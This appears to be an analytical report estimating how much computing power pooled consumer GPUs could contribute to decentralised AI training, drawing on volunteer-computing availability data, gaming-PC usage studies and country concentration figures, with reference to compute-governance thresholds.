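# Availability, dropout and recruitment limits on pooling consumer computers for AI training

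## Pooling privately owned machines for one training run

Pooling consumer computers for AI training means connecting the graphics processors (GPUs) in many privately owned machines over the internet to train one model together. A GPU carries out many simple calculations at the same time, which suits it to both computer games and the arithmetic of neural networks. Private computers contain a great many GPUs. The installed base is all consumer GPUs in use at a given date, whether or not their owners would ever share them. Software that can train a language model across such machines already exists, but it is much less clear how many machines one party could bring together for a run.

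A host is a privately owned computer, including its GPU or GPUs, that has joined a pool or could join one. A node is a host, or one GPU in a host, that takes part in a particular run. The organizer is the single party that recruits the hosts and directs their work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves "distributed" for runs that a central party coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for runs on community machines without such a party. A run in which one organizer uses strangers' computers falls between the two. So do existing projects, since according to the paper no training protocol had yet fully eliminated central control.

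### What the machines compute and exchange

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. To train it, the machines run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, and work out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error. Together, these nudges are called the gradient. The machines change the weights slightly in that direction, then take the next batch.

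Training a model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 8.6 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens therefore takes about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step, so machines that share the work need one another's changes before they can continue. In a data centre, the chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* points out that the more GPUs a run uses, the more data has to move every second. So adding machines makes this harder.

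The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Every node holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The nodes then average their updates, an exchange called an all-reduce, so that every copy ends the step with the same weights. Over home internet, this exchange takes far longer than the rest of the step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. Each update requires moving 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits, which takes about eight days at a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The full run needs about 235,000 updates, which would take about 5,000 years.

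The main remedy is to exchange data less often. With DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each node takes up to 500 steps alone before it averages with the others, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold for a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of model copies. On Epoch AI's reading of later experiments, going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as giving up a third of the computing power. Nobody knows how large the loss would be with thousands of copies. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) had to calibrate a model of the losses on experiments with 16 copies or fewer.

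Keeping a full copy on every machine also requires a model small enough to fit. CrowdGPT gives its client software the starting weights as one file of about 1 gigabyte, which almost any gaming card can hold. The weights of an 8.6-billion-parameter model take up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Training also needs memory for gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which brings the total to more than gaming cards hold.

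Pipeline parallelism avoids this by cutting the model into consecutive stages and giving each node only one. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a run of this kind that their company, Pluralis Research, opened to outside contributors in May 2026. They divided 32 layers among seven stages. A node in the first stage runs a text through its layers, and the result goes to a node in the second stage, and so on until the last stage computes the error. Correction signals then travel back through the same nodes, and each node computes the gradient for its own layers.

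The intermediate results for a text of 4,096 tokens take up about 336 megabits at each boundary between stages, because each token requires 5,120 numbers of 16 bits. Sending them takes more than five seconds at 60 megabits per second. Pluralis compresses these results about a hundredfold.

In practice the two methods are used together. Several nodes hold copies of the same stage and work on different texts, which is data parallelism within the stage. In the Pluralis run, these copies averaged only 5% of their weights at a time, once every 20 steps, in the background. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* explains that this duplication also lets single machines join or leave without stopping the run. However, the total number of machines doesn't determine the run's speed. Every text must pass through all the stages, so the slowest stage limits the whole run, and spare nodes in other stages don't make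 it faster.

### Why the number matters for policy

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) summarises the standard argument that computing power is attractive to regulators because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Enforcement is easiest when the hardware is in one place. Rahman notes that a frontier-scale data centre uses so much power and land that grid monitoring and satellite pictures can track it. One proposal for an international agreement would also require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips), a threshold far above the power of a gaming PC.

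The worry is that somebody could train a large model on machines too small and too scattered for this kind of monitoring to detect. The legal thresholds would still apply to such a run, but the authorities might not know it was happening. Kryś and colleagues add that, with no central site, the authorities might also have no obvious way to stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

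Nobody has established how much computing power pooled consumer machines could supply. Epoch AI thinks that engineers can overcome the bandwidth problem, but it is uncertain how much computing power such networks can gather and doubts that they will reach frontier amounts this decade. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead in any case, and call for a precise estimate of the computing power consumer GPUs could supply.

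Rahman's analysis concerns a well-funded developer who buys hardware and spreads it over small sites. That developer doesn't need to persuade strangers to contribute their computers, and its chips can run day and night. Rahman treats dropout as a minor matter, partly because Meta had only about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours when training Llama 3.1. This assumption is fair for chips that the developer owns but not for home gaming PCs. Even if few home computers turn out to be recruitable, the concern about hidden clusters of purchased chips is as strong as before.

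### Donated, rented and rewarded machines

Organizers have so far pooled private machines in three ways. The oldest is volunteer computing, in which owners donate their machines' spare time. Examples include SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope data for signals, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, and the many projects on the BOINC platform. Kryś and colleagues cite a peak of about 280,000 GPUs for Folding@home, but they warn against assuming that its raw computing power would carry over to AI training, which is a very different workload.

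On rental marketplaces, owners rent out their GPUs by the hour. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, reported roughly 2,000 budget-tier machines on one marketplace, vast.ai, and a median price of $0.34 an hour for an RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card from 2020. Newer firms want to add ordinary gaming PCs to this market, though Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* calls their profitability unproven.

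The third way is to pay in tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware can join a cryptocurrency network, which issues coins for completing computations that it can check. Bitcoin is the best-known example. Basu estimated that Pearl, a newer network that is meant to produce AI work as a by-product of mining, had the equivalent of about 320,000 GPUs.

These pools overlap, so one machine can be counted in the totals of both a marketplace and a mining network. In the weeks after Pearl's mining software came out in May 2026, the share of vast.ai's budget GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, which Basu attributes largely to miners renting them. Open training runs can also include machines other than home computers. Pluralis describes its own runs as a mix of home GPUs, cloud instances and marketplace machines.

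A company that already has software on many computers might not need any of these channels. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026) describes a Microsoft patent filing for a system that would use idle gaming PCs. The filing, published on 5 November 2026, also covers laptops and smartphones, and the rewards it mentions include store credit and access to advanced AI models, according to *Un brevet de Microsoft décrit une rémunération pour l'entraînement d'IA*. Microsoft has unusual reach, but the filing only describes an idea.

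### Four counts of one pool

"The size of the pool" can mean the number of GPUs installed, ever registered, online at one moment, or doing useful work at that moment. A hypothetical town has 100,000 consumer GPUs, one per computer, and an organizer who has been recruiting there for a year.

| Count | GPUs | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in the town | 100,000 | |
| Ever registered with the pool | 2,000 | 2% |
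| Online at nine this evening | 500 | 25% |
| Doing useful work at nine this evening | 400 | 80% |

The organizer has 0.4% of the town's GPUs at work. Measuring the pool's strength by the registered figure would overstate it fivefold. The registered figure also never falls when owners leave. If all 2,000 owners lost interest over the next year and 2,000 others replaced them, the register would show 4,000, but still only 500 machines would be online in the evening.

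Real pools show the same gaps, but the reasons need checking in each case. In the Pluralis run, 612 distinct clients asked to join, the organizers admitted 208 of them at least once, and about 61 contributor nodes were online at a time. Pluralis had set a cap of 60, so the last figure is weak evidence of how many machines the owners could have kept connected. The admission records did not reliably show which nodes were online, so Avraham and colleagues used a monitor that read the entries live nodes keep renewing. Even a node that was online might not yet be contributing to the result, because a newcomer with out-of-date weights first spent 500 steps catching up.

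Pearl is the extreme case. Its network checks that a miner has multiplied two matrices correctly, but not that the matrices come from an AI model, so random numbers pass. Basu concludes that the whole network, equivalent to 320,000 GPUs, was producing no useful AI computation. That figure is converted from the network's total hashing rate, at about 75 trillion hashes per second per GPU, and is not a count of machines. Basu bases the conclusion mainly on finding no trace of AI software in the most widely used mining program, but grants that such a search cannot be conclusive. Miners earn the same coins for random matrices as for real ones, with less effort, so they have an incentive to use random ones. An organizer who wants training has to pay for training specifically and have a way to check that it was done.

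Several limits account for the difference between the first and last rows of the table. Owners switch their machines off or want them for games, so a recruited host can compute only part of the time. Its availability is the fraction of all time during which it is on, connected and free to compute. Each unbroken period of availability is called a session, and the host lifetime ends when the owner loses interest and the sessions stop for good. Machines in the same time zone also tend to go offline together.

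Churn, the continual joining and leaving of machines, also reduces training time. Each new node must warm up by downloading and updating its part of the model, so only a fraction of its connected time is useful. Even during that time, its relative efficiency, the training it delivers per unit of rated computing power compared with a data centre doing the same job, is likely to be below one.

Hardware reduces the pool further, since only a qualifying fraction of the installed base has the memory and connection that a run requires. The joining rate is the share of those machines' owners who enrol at a given reward. It depends on how many will take part for nothing and on the reservation price of the rest, which is the lowest hourly payment at which an owner will keep a machine connected. Cryptocurrency mining has already provided a large-scale test of how much payment can change that rate.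 Multiplying these fractions together gives the share of the installed base that one organizer could have at work at the same moment.

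## How often machines are available and how long they stay

The largest datasets on how often private computers are free to compute, and for how long, come from SETI@home, whose software logged hundreds of thousands of volunteers' machines between 2006 and 2010. The logs cover CPUs rather than GPUs, and the volunteers were unusually keen, so the figures need correcting before they can be applied to gaming PCs.

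### What availability measures

Availability, a, covers a host's whole lifetime, from its first contact with the pool to its last. If the host's sessions last U hours on average and the gaps between them last D hours, then

a = U / (U + D)

Hosts with the same availability can lose very different amounts of time to rejoining a training run. A gaming PC that computes from six in the evening until six in the morning every day has an availability of 0.5, and so does a machine that alternates around the clock between fifteen minutes of computing and fifteen minutes of interruption. The first has one session a day and the second has 48. If a node needs ten minutes to catch up with the run each time it comes back, the first machine loses ten minutes a day and the second loses eight hours.

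If hosts come and go independently, the average availability is enough to predict how many in a large pool are online. With 10,000 hosts and an average availability of 0.4, about 4,000 would be online at any moment. The standard deviation would be at most √(10,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or 49 hosts, so the total would vary little. Real pools vary more because many owners go to bed at the same time, so their hosts don't come and go independently.

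### Time on, connected and free

SETI@home volunteers install the BOINC client, a program that fetches tasks and runs them in the background. Anderson and Fedak's *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* uses the client's reports on 331,785 computers that had completed work in the two weeks before 10 February 2006.

On average, the client was running 81% of the time (the on-fraction). It starts when the computer starts, so this is roughly the share of time the computer was switched on. While the client was running, the host had a network connection 83% of the time (the connected-fraction), and the owner's settings allowed the client to compute 84% of the time (the active-fraction). When allowed to compute, the client got 89.9% of the processor's time, a figure Anderson and Fedak call CPU efficiency. Other programs used most of the rest.

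A training node has to be on, connected and free at the same time. Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.84 = 0.56. But some volunteers in 2006 still had dial-up modems, and the connected fraction was close to 1 for hosts on DSL or a local network. Setting that fraction to 1 raises the product to 0.68, which is a better guide to a home with broadband.

Anderson and Fedak combine their averages into a formula for the total computing power X that a project can draw on:

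X = arrival rate × lifetime × CPUs per host × FLOPS per CPU × CPU efficiency × on-fraction × active-fraction × (1 / redundancy) × resource share

The first four terms describe the hardware and came to about 535 teraFLOPS (535 trillion operations a second) for SETI@home. The other five multiply to 0.28, which reduces that to 149.8 teraFLOPS.

The 0.28 factor reflects more than availability. Half of the computing power went to redundancy, because SETI@home gave every task to two volunteers and compared their answers. Another 8% went to other projects that the same volunteers supported. Without those two terms, the factor is 0.61. The formula also leaves out the connected fraction, since a SETI@home host could fetch a task and work on it offline. A training node can't stay offline for long, so a version for training would need that term back.

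Multiplying these averages assumes that the factors are independent. Suppose half the hosts are on all the time and the rest 60% of the time, for an average on-fraction of 0.8, and that the active-fraction is also 1 for half the hosts and 0.6 for the rest. If the always-on hosts may always compute, the true average of the product is (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68. If the always-on hosts are instead the ones whose owners restrict computing, it is 0.6. The formula gives 0.64 in both cases, so the error is small when the fractions are this high.

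Anderson and Fedak put SETI@home's sustained rate at 95.5 teraFLOPS, only about two-thirds of the 149.8 their formula gives. They don't explain the gap, and correlation between the factors is unlikely to account for all of it. The formula's result is best treated as an upper limit.

### How long hosts stay

The first two terms of the formula give the size of the pool. On average, the number of active hosts equals the arrival rate times the average lifetime. Suppose that 1,000 hosts join every day and stay for 91 days on average. Each day's arrivals spend a combined 91,000 days in the pool, so over the long run the pool averages 91,000 hosts. The average would be the same if half the hosts left at once and the others stayed for six months.

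Anderson and Fedak measured an average host lifetime of 91 days. At that rate, a pool of 331,785 hosts needs about 3,600 new hosts every day to keep its size. A burst of publicity can't sustain this for long. SETI@home's arrivals jumped after public-relations events, but hosts that join in a burst also leave over the following months.

The true average lifetime was probably longer than 91 days. Anderson and Fedak counted only hosts that had made no contact for at least a month, which excluded hosts that were still active, including those that stayed longest. Some volunteers also reset their software, so the records show one machine as two hosts with shorter lifetimes.

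Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010), in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*, had nearly five years of SETI@home records, covering 2.7 million hosts. They found that lifetimes fit a Weibull distribution, in which the share of hosts still present after t days is

S(t) = exp(−(t / 135)^0.58)

Under this curve, hosts stay a mean of about 213 days but a median of only 72. The exponent is below 1, so the risk of leaving falls the longer a host has stayed. About 34% of hosts leave within the first month. About 17% last a year, and those hosts have only an 8% chance of leaving in the next month.

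These figures agree well with the arrival rule. With 2.7 million hosts over 56 months, roughly 1,600 arrived per day, and 1,600 × 213 is about 340,000. Heien and colleagues counted between 300,000 and 350,000 active hosts throughout the period. (The estimate is slightly high, because some of the 2.7 million were already there at the start.)

Most members of a long-running pool have been in it for a long time, although most new recruits soon leave. A new pool has no long-term members, so in its first months it loses people much faster than a mature pool of the same size. A training run might take place entirely within those months.

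Heien and colleagues also found that better-equipped hosts tended to have shorter lifetimes, but couldn't identify why. Part of the pattern may come from the dates of the data. A computer that joined in 2010 can't have a recorded lifetime of two years in data that end in September 2010, and newer computers are usually better equipped. If the effect is real, multiplying the average lifetime by the average speed of new arrivals would overstate the pool's power, because that calculation assumes lifetime and speed are independent.

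### How long sessions last

SETI@home's machines differed from one another, so an average availability of about 60% does not describe them all. Kondo, Andrzejak and Anderson, in *On Correlated Availability in Internet-Distributed Systems*, modified the BOINC client to record when a host's processor became free and when it stopped being free. They collected logs from 112,268 hosts, about 81% of them in homes, between April 2007 and February 2008.

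Mean availability was 62% and the median was 67%, close to the 68% implied by Anderson and Fedak's on-fraction and active-fraction. More than 40% of the hosts were available at least 80% of the time, and the rest were spread almost evenly between 0 and 80%. Hosts that were available at least 90% of the time supplied 40% of the processor time. Completely dedicated machines supplied less than 5% of the computing power, so the pool did not depend on a few home servers. Kondo and colleagues also found little correlation between a host's availability and its speed, which supports at least one part of the independence assumption.

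The average session length of each host had a mean of 20 hours and a median of 8 across hosts. The mean is much higher because a few hosts run for days without a break. For example, if five hosts have average sessions of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 70 hours, the median is 8 and the mean is 20, and only one host exceeds the mean.

The home machines were available for a smaller share of the time than company machines in an earlier study, by a factor of 1.3, but their sessions were about five times as long. Kondo and colleagues conclude that people at home switch their computers off more but leave them idle for longer while they are on. An office computer may stay on all week, but frequent use interrupts its idle periods.

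Even the median of 8 hours overstates the typical session. For *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, Javadi, Kondo and colleagues collected logs of the same kind from about 230,000 hosts up to January 2009. The logs contain 102 million sessions and 57,800 years of processor time, an average of about five hours per session. This is lower than the 20-hour average because it gives equal weight to each session rather than each host, and hosts with short sessions have many more of them.

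The five-hour figure is the right one for estimating churn. The arrival rule applies to sessions as well as to lifetimes, so the number of hosts online equals the number of sessions that start per hour times the average session length in hours. If 10,000 hosts are online and sessions last five hours on average, 2,000 sessions start and 2,000 end every hour. Using the 20-hour average would give 500, a fourfold underestimate. But many of these endings are only pauses, when the owner starts using the computer again and it stays on and connected. A node that pauses for a few minutes doesn't have to download the model again, so real departures would be fewer.

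Javadi and colleagues found that, in a subset of hosts, the longest 20% of sessions contained about 90% of the available time. An organizer that waited to give new arrivals work until they had stayed for a while would therefore lose fairly little of that time.

That subset consists of the hosts whose sessions were random, in the sense that the length of one told nothing about the length of the next. Javadi and colleagues tested 168,751 hosts for trends and for runs of unusually long or short sessions and gaps. Only 21% passed every test. These hosts fell into six groups:

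| Share of random hosts | Mean session (hours) | Mean gap (hours) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 4.6 | 13.2 | 26% |
| 9% | 15.6 | 11.9 | 57% |
| 9% | 30.5 | 11.9 | 72% |
| 11% | 51.7 | 11.4 | 82% |
| 4% | 90.2 | 17.4 | 84% |
| 0.4% | 132.7 | 12.2 | 92% |

The availability column is the mean session divided by the sum of the mean session and the mean gap. Mean gaps range only from 11 to 17 hours, but mean sessions vary almost thirtyfold. Two groups with nearly the same availability, 82% and 84%, have mean sessions of 52 and 90 hours. Two-thirds of the random hosts look like ordinary household computers that people switch on for part of the day. The average availability of the six groups, weighted by how many hosts were active at a time, is about 47%, well below the 62% that Kondo and colleagues found for their whole sample.

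A Gamma distribution fits the sessions best in five of the groups, and a Weibull distribution fits best in the largest. All have shape parameters well below 1, so a session becomes less likely to end the longer it has lasted. A host that has been computing since yesterday is therefore more likely to stay for the next hour than one that has just arrived. The gaps between sessions mostly follow a hyper-exponential distribution, a mixture of several exponential distributions, which might result from a combination of brief interruptions and long absences.

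For the other 79% of hosts, past sessions help predict future ones. In *Modeling and Analysis of Resources Availability in Volunteer Computing Systems*, Javadi, Matawie and Anderson found that these hosts' session lengths stay correlated over long periods. They measured this with the Hurst parameter, which is 0.5 for a series without memory and approaches 1 for a series with very long memory. It was 0.71 for these hosts and between 0.61 and 0.65 for the random groups. The difference is modest, but it gives an organizer some reason to keep records on each host and rely most on those with a good history.

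### From volunteers to gaming PCs

All of these machines belonged to people who had chosen to donate. Anderson and Fedak estimated that about one PC in a thousand took part in volunteer computing in 2006, and their other figures show that the owners were committed. BOINC stopped computing by default when somebody was using the computer, but 72% of SETI@home's users had changed this setting to let it continue. About 59% of the hosts belonged to people with more than one, and two people had 4,770 hosts between them.

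Household computers in general are on for much less of the day. *Computer usage and national energy consumption* (Desroches, Fuchs and colleagues, 2014) reports power readings taken every two minutes from 64 home computers near San Francisco in 2012, for almost six weeks on average. The 45 desktops were on for a mean of 7.3 hours a day (30% of the time) and a median of 4.2 hours (18%), compared with 81% of the time for SETI@home's hosts. As in the volunteers' data, a few machines that ran nearly all day raised the mean.

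The sample was small, but sampling error can't explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the desktops' mean runs from 5.4 to 9.6 hours a day, and even the upper end is only 40% of the day. The choice of homes could have biased the result in either direction. Desroches and colleagues suspect that these households used computers more than most Americans did. But they recruited the households through a free energy-audit programme, and people who sign up for one may be quicker to switch devices off.

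There are two likely reasons why volunteers' machines were on so much more. People whose computers are always on may have been more willing to join, since joining took little effort. If so, availability will fall towards the household average as the pool grows beyond enthusiasts. Or joining may have led people to leave their computers on, in which case ordinary owners could also reach high availability if somebody asked or paid them. None of these measurements followed the same computers before and after their owners joined, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

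Habits and software have also changed since 2012. Desroches and colleagues recommended that computers go into a low-power mode by default when nobody is using them. If manufacturers have done this, an unattended PC is now available for fewer hours. A pool's software could keep the PC awake with the owner's permission, but the owner would pay for more electricity.

Owners are more likely to notice GPU tasks than CPU tasks. BOINC runs CPU tasks at the lowest priority, so they give way to whatever the owner is doing, but it runs GPU tasks at normal priority because they perform poorly at low priority (Anderson, 2018, *BOINC*). A CPU also often has capacity to spare during office work or browsing, while a demanding game can use all of a GPU's capacity.

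By 2018, BOINC had about 700,000 active devices with 560,000 GPUs. Anderson puts the availability of desktop computers at about 60%, but he takes this figure from earlier studies, so it is not evidence that availability had held steady. The BOINC client keeps separate availability averages for processors and GPUs and reports them to each project's server. Those averages would be a much better guide to GPU availability than the processor logs, though they would still cover only volunteers' machines.

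Gamers typically play for only a few hours a day. A Berkeley Lab study for the California Energy Commission (2021) sorted desktop gamers into four types, whose play ranged from about 30 minutes to 7 hours a day. People play more on mid-range and high-end machines than on entry-level ones, so the GPUs an organizer most wants also spend the most time on games. *Taming the energy use of gaming computers* (Mills and Mills, 2015) used market research in which dedicated gamers played for 4.4 hours a day across all types of device, and mainstream and casual players for about 1.5. In a 2026 survey by the electricity retailer Payless Power, American players reported an average of 13.6 hours a week, or just under two hours a day.

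Even seven hours of play a day leaves seventeen hours without play, so the availability of most gaming PCs depends much more on whether they are awake during those hours than on how much their owners play.

The evidence on this is weaker, because it is mostly assumptions and self-reports. Mills and Mills assumed that a gaming PC is off for 8 hours a day, according to a question-and-answer page that shares their study's title, *Taming the energy use of gaming computers*. After 4.4 hours of play, that would leave at most 11.6 hours, and the PC might be asleep for some of them. USAFacts' research summary, *How environmentally friendly are video games*, reports that even the most extreme gamers' systems spend more time in standby than in play.

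Respondents to the Payless Power survey said their gaming setups sat idle for an average of 8.1 hours a day. According to GamesBeat, the survey covered 1,000 adults, 61% of whom sometimes leave the setup running to download updates while they sleep or are out. The figures include consoles, and few people know exactly how long their computer idles. But the survey suggests that many gamers don't mind leaving a machine on overnight when they get something out of it.

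### A range for availability

The sources give four starting figures for how often a recruited gaming PC is available. Three of them must be reduced to account for time spent playing, because the original figures describe whole computers or processors.

| Starting point | Hours free per day | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Household desktop, on for 7.3 hours, less 2 hours of play | 5.3 | 0.22 |
| Gamers' own estimate of idle time | 8.1 | 0.34 |
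| Gaming PC, off for 8 hours, less 4.4 hours of play | at most 11.6 | at most 0.48 |
| SETI@home host, available 62% of the time, less 2 to 4.4 hours of play | 10.5 to 12.9 | 0.44 to 0.54 |

A reasonable range for a is 0.2 to 0.6, with a central value of 0.4. The low end assumes that owners install the software and change nothing else. It uses the mean for household desktops rather than the median, because the total number of machines online depends on the mean.

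The high end is for a pool of enthusiasts. It is slightly above the last row of the table because that row probably deducts too much playing time. Some volunteers had set BOINC to stop while they were using the computer, so the 62% already excludes their playing time. A much higher figure would require gamers to leave their machines on for longer than SETI@home's volunteers did.

The central value assumes that a large pool would contain both kinds of owner. It is also close to the figure for the random SETI@home hosts, whose average of 47% would fall to 39% after subtracting two hours of play a day.

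An organizer that pays for every hour online might get availability above 0.6. An owner who plays for 4.4 hours a day and keeps the PC awake the rest of the time could reach 0.82. How many owners would do this depends on what they earn after paying for electricity. Session logs from paid gaming PCs would be better evidence than any of the figures above, because they would cover the right hardware and incentive.

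The range applies only to active hosts, not to every host ever registered. Of the 2.7 million SETI@home hosts that Heien and colleagues studied, about 12% were active at any one time. If those hosts were available 62% of the time, around 200,000 could compute at once, or about 7.5% of the total.

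## Where the machines are and when many leave at once

A pool of 10,000 hosts with SETI@home's mean availability of 0.62 has 6,200 hosts online on average. A training run that needs 6,000 hosts at every moment could still fail, because the number online could drop below 6,000 if hosts tend to be offline at the same times.

### Why a small correlation matters

Suppose a pool has n hosts with availability a, and r is the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if the presence of one host tells nothing about the other, and 1 if they always come and go together. The variance of the number online is

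n·a·(1−a)·[1 + (n−1)r]

The variance in the number of available hosts is the sum of a(1−a) for each host and r·a(1−a) for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of hosts, where a is the probability that a host is available and r is the correlation between two hosts. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) uses the same formula for correlated yes-or-no events in general, such as loans that default together.

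For 10,000 hosts and a = 0.62, the standard deviation is about 49 hosts if r = 0 and about 490 if r = 0.01. A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to notice in a single pair, where one host being online raises the chance that the other is online from 62% to 62.4%, but the effect adds up over the pool's 50 million pairs. Recruiting more hosts doesn't help much. In a pool of a million, the standard deviation would still be 4.9% of the pool if r = 0.01, compared with 0.05% if r = 0.

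The formula treats all hosts as equally available. In Kondo and colleagues' data, availability had a standard deviation of 0.32 across hosts. Accounting for this variation would reduce the 49 to about 36, a far smaller change than the effect of correlation.

Even a correct standard deviation doesn't determine how low the number of hosts online can fall. With r = 0.01, the number might rise and fall smoothly each day between about 5,500 and 6,900, or it might stay near 6,200 all year except for 53 hours when every host is offline. Both patterns have the same average and standard deviation. An organizer can plan around the daily cycle, but losing every host stops the run.

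### Daily cycles

Kondo and colleagues added up the processor time available in each three-hour slot of the day. Across all hosts, adjusted to local time, availability was slightly lower between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Daily variation was larger in the time zone of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium, where availability from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. was about 20% below its maximum. In the zone that includes the eastern United States and Canada, availability dipped only slightly during working hours. They suggest that Europeans tend to switch their computers off at night and Americans leave them on. Availability hardly differed between days of the week.

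If hosts share a daily cycle but are otherwise independent, r equals the variance of their shared availability over the day, divided by a(1−a). A smooth cycle with a low point 20% below its peak gives r = 0.01, and an abrupt 20% drop lasting nine hours would give about 0.018. So the European pattern would raise the standard deviation at least tenfold.

Opposite habits can also cancel out in totals. Kondo and colleagues therefore marked each host 1 or 0 for each of the 168 hours of the week, with 1 meaning it was available at least 75% of the time in that hour, and sorted about 50,000 hosts into five clusters with similar patterns. The two largest clusters held 88% of the hosts: 21,201 that were nearly always available and 22,810 that rarely reached 75% in any hour. The remaining 12% formed three clusters with regular timetables, often about 12 hours on and 12 hours off, and some were on while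 others were off. They may have been in different time zones, or their owners may have had different habits.

Javadi and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of hosts have repeated daily cycles, but the 75% threshold misses weaker daily patterns. A host that is available 70% of the time by day and 30% at night would get a 0 for every hour, although thousands of such hosts would produce a large daily swing in the number of available machines.

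Gaming PCs probably have a stronger daily cycle than SETI@home's hosts, since many are used for games in the evening and are off or asleep overnight. If availability in one time zone moves smoothly between 0.2 and 0.6, around the central estimate of 0.4, r is about 0.08. A pool of 10,000 hosts would then have 4,000 online on average, but 2,000 at the low point of every day.

### Jobs that wait for every host

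How much an absence slows a job depends on whether the other hosts can continue without the missing one. Kondo and colleagues simulated a job that gave each host one task, which would take an hour on a dedicated machine. All the hosts had to synchronize every ten minutes, so if one went offline, the rest waited until it came back.

The simulation replayed logs from the first week of February 2008 and compared three ways to choose hosts. The first picked hosts at random, as BOINC did. The second ranked them by availability over the previous two months, then by speed. The third picked hosts of similar speed from the cluster that was nearly always available. The third method never took more than twice as long as the fastest of the three, and was often at least ten times faster than the other two.

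Ranking by availability failed badly once the job reached 300 hosts, because it then included one host that had been available in December and January but was almost always absent in the test week, which delayed all the others. The clustering method had left this host out because its absences came in long stretches. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of clustering, though, since only the clustering method also matched hosts closely by speed.

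In *Modeling and Optimizing Availability of Non-Dedicated Resources*, Andrzejak and Kondo show that the chance of losing at least one host rises quickly with group size, even when hosts leave independently. If each host has a probability p of dropping out during some period, the probability that at least one of n hosts does so is 1 − (1−p)^n. They consider a 20% dropout probability over two hours realistic for SETI@home. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one host is 59% for a group of four, 89% for ten and more than 99% for 32.

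Spare hosts can solve most of this problem if the job can use them. Andrzejak and Kondo picked hosts that they predicted would stay for four hours, and counted how often enough of them stayed. Among hosts that behaved fairly regularly, starting with 35% more than the job needed was enough at least 95% of the time. Among less regular hosts, reaching that success rate took more than 45% extra, and only groups that needed 256 or 1,024 hosts reached it.

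Large groups did better, which suggests that over four hours, hosts scattered around the world left mostly independently. Independent departures average out in a large group, but group size would have helped much less if most hosts had left together. A simple prediction that each host would remain in its current state worked about as well as more sophisticated methods. Home computers were harder to predict than those at work or school.

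### Concentration by country

Hosts in the same country share night-time, electricity markets and a government. In Anderson and Fedak's data from 2006, the United States had about 40% of SETI@home's hosts. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom together had 57%, and the top ten countries had 76%. These figures rely on the countries volunteers stated, which roughly matched the time zones their computers reported.

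Current figures on where volunteers' GPUs are located are hard to find. In a Folding@home forum thread, *See % or FLOPS each country is contributing*, a reply pointed to one researcher's map, which covered only his own projects for a single month. Studies of other networks give a rough idea. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) located 152,137 internet addresses at which outsiders could reach Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) located the machines that keep cryptocurrency networks running. For comparison, Epoch AI has estimated where the computing power of large GPU clusters is located.

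| Machines | Year | Largest shares | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETI@home hosts | 2006 | US 40%, Germany 10%, UK 7% | Top ten: 76% |
| Reachable Ollama servers | 2026 | China 29%, US 22%, Germany 9% | Top ten: 81% |
| Cryptocurrency nodes | 2025 | US and Germany: over 50% | Top nine: over 80% |
| GPU clusters, by performance | 2025 | US about 75%, China 15% | Top two: about 90% |

The Ollama servers and cryptocurrency nodes are not a sample of gaming PCs, because many are rented servers and most home computers sit behind routers that hide them from such scans. The Ollama figures also give more weight to machines that stayed reachable for many days. Still, most machines in each of these networks are in a few countries. The largest change since 2006 is the increase in China's share, as China was not among SETI@home's top ten countries.

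The sum of the squared country shares, known as the Herfindahl index, is the probability that two randomly chosen machines are in the same country. It is 0.15 for the Ollama servers and about 0.18 for SETI@home's hosts. If hosts in the same country have a correlation of 0.05 and hosts in different countries are independent, the average correlation r is 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.009. That is almost the 0.01 that raised the standard deviation tenfold.

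### Concentration by owner

An owner with many machines can withdraw them all at once. In 2006, the roughly 1% of SETI@home users with more than ten hosts held about 14% of the hosts. Two hosts picked at random had only about a one in 7,000 chance of sharing an owner, and were far more likely to be in the same country.

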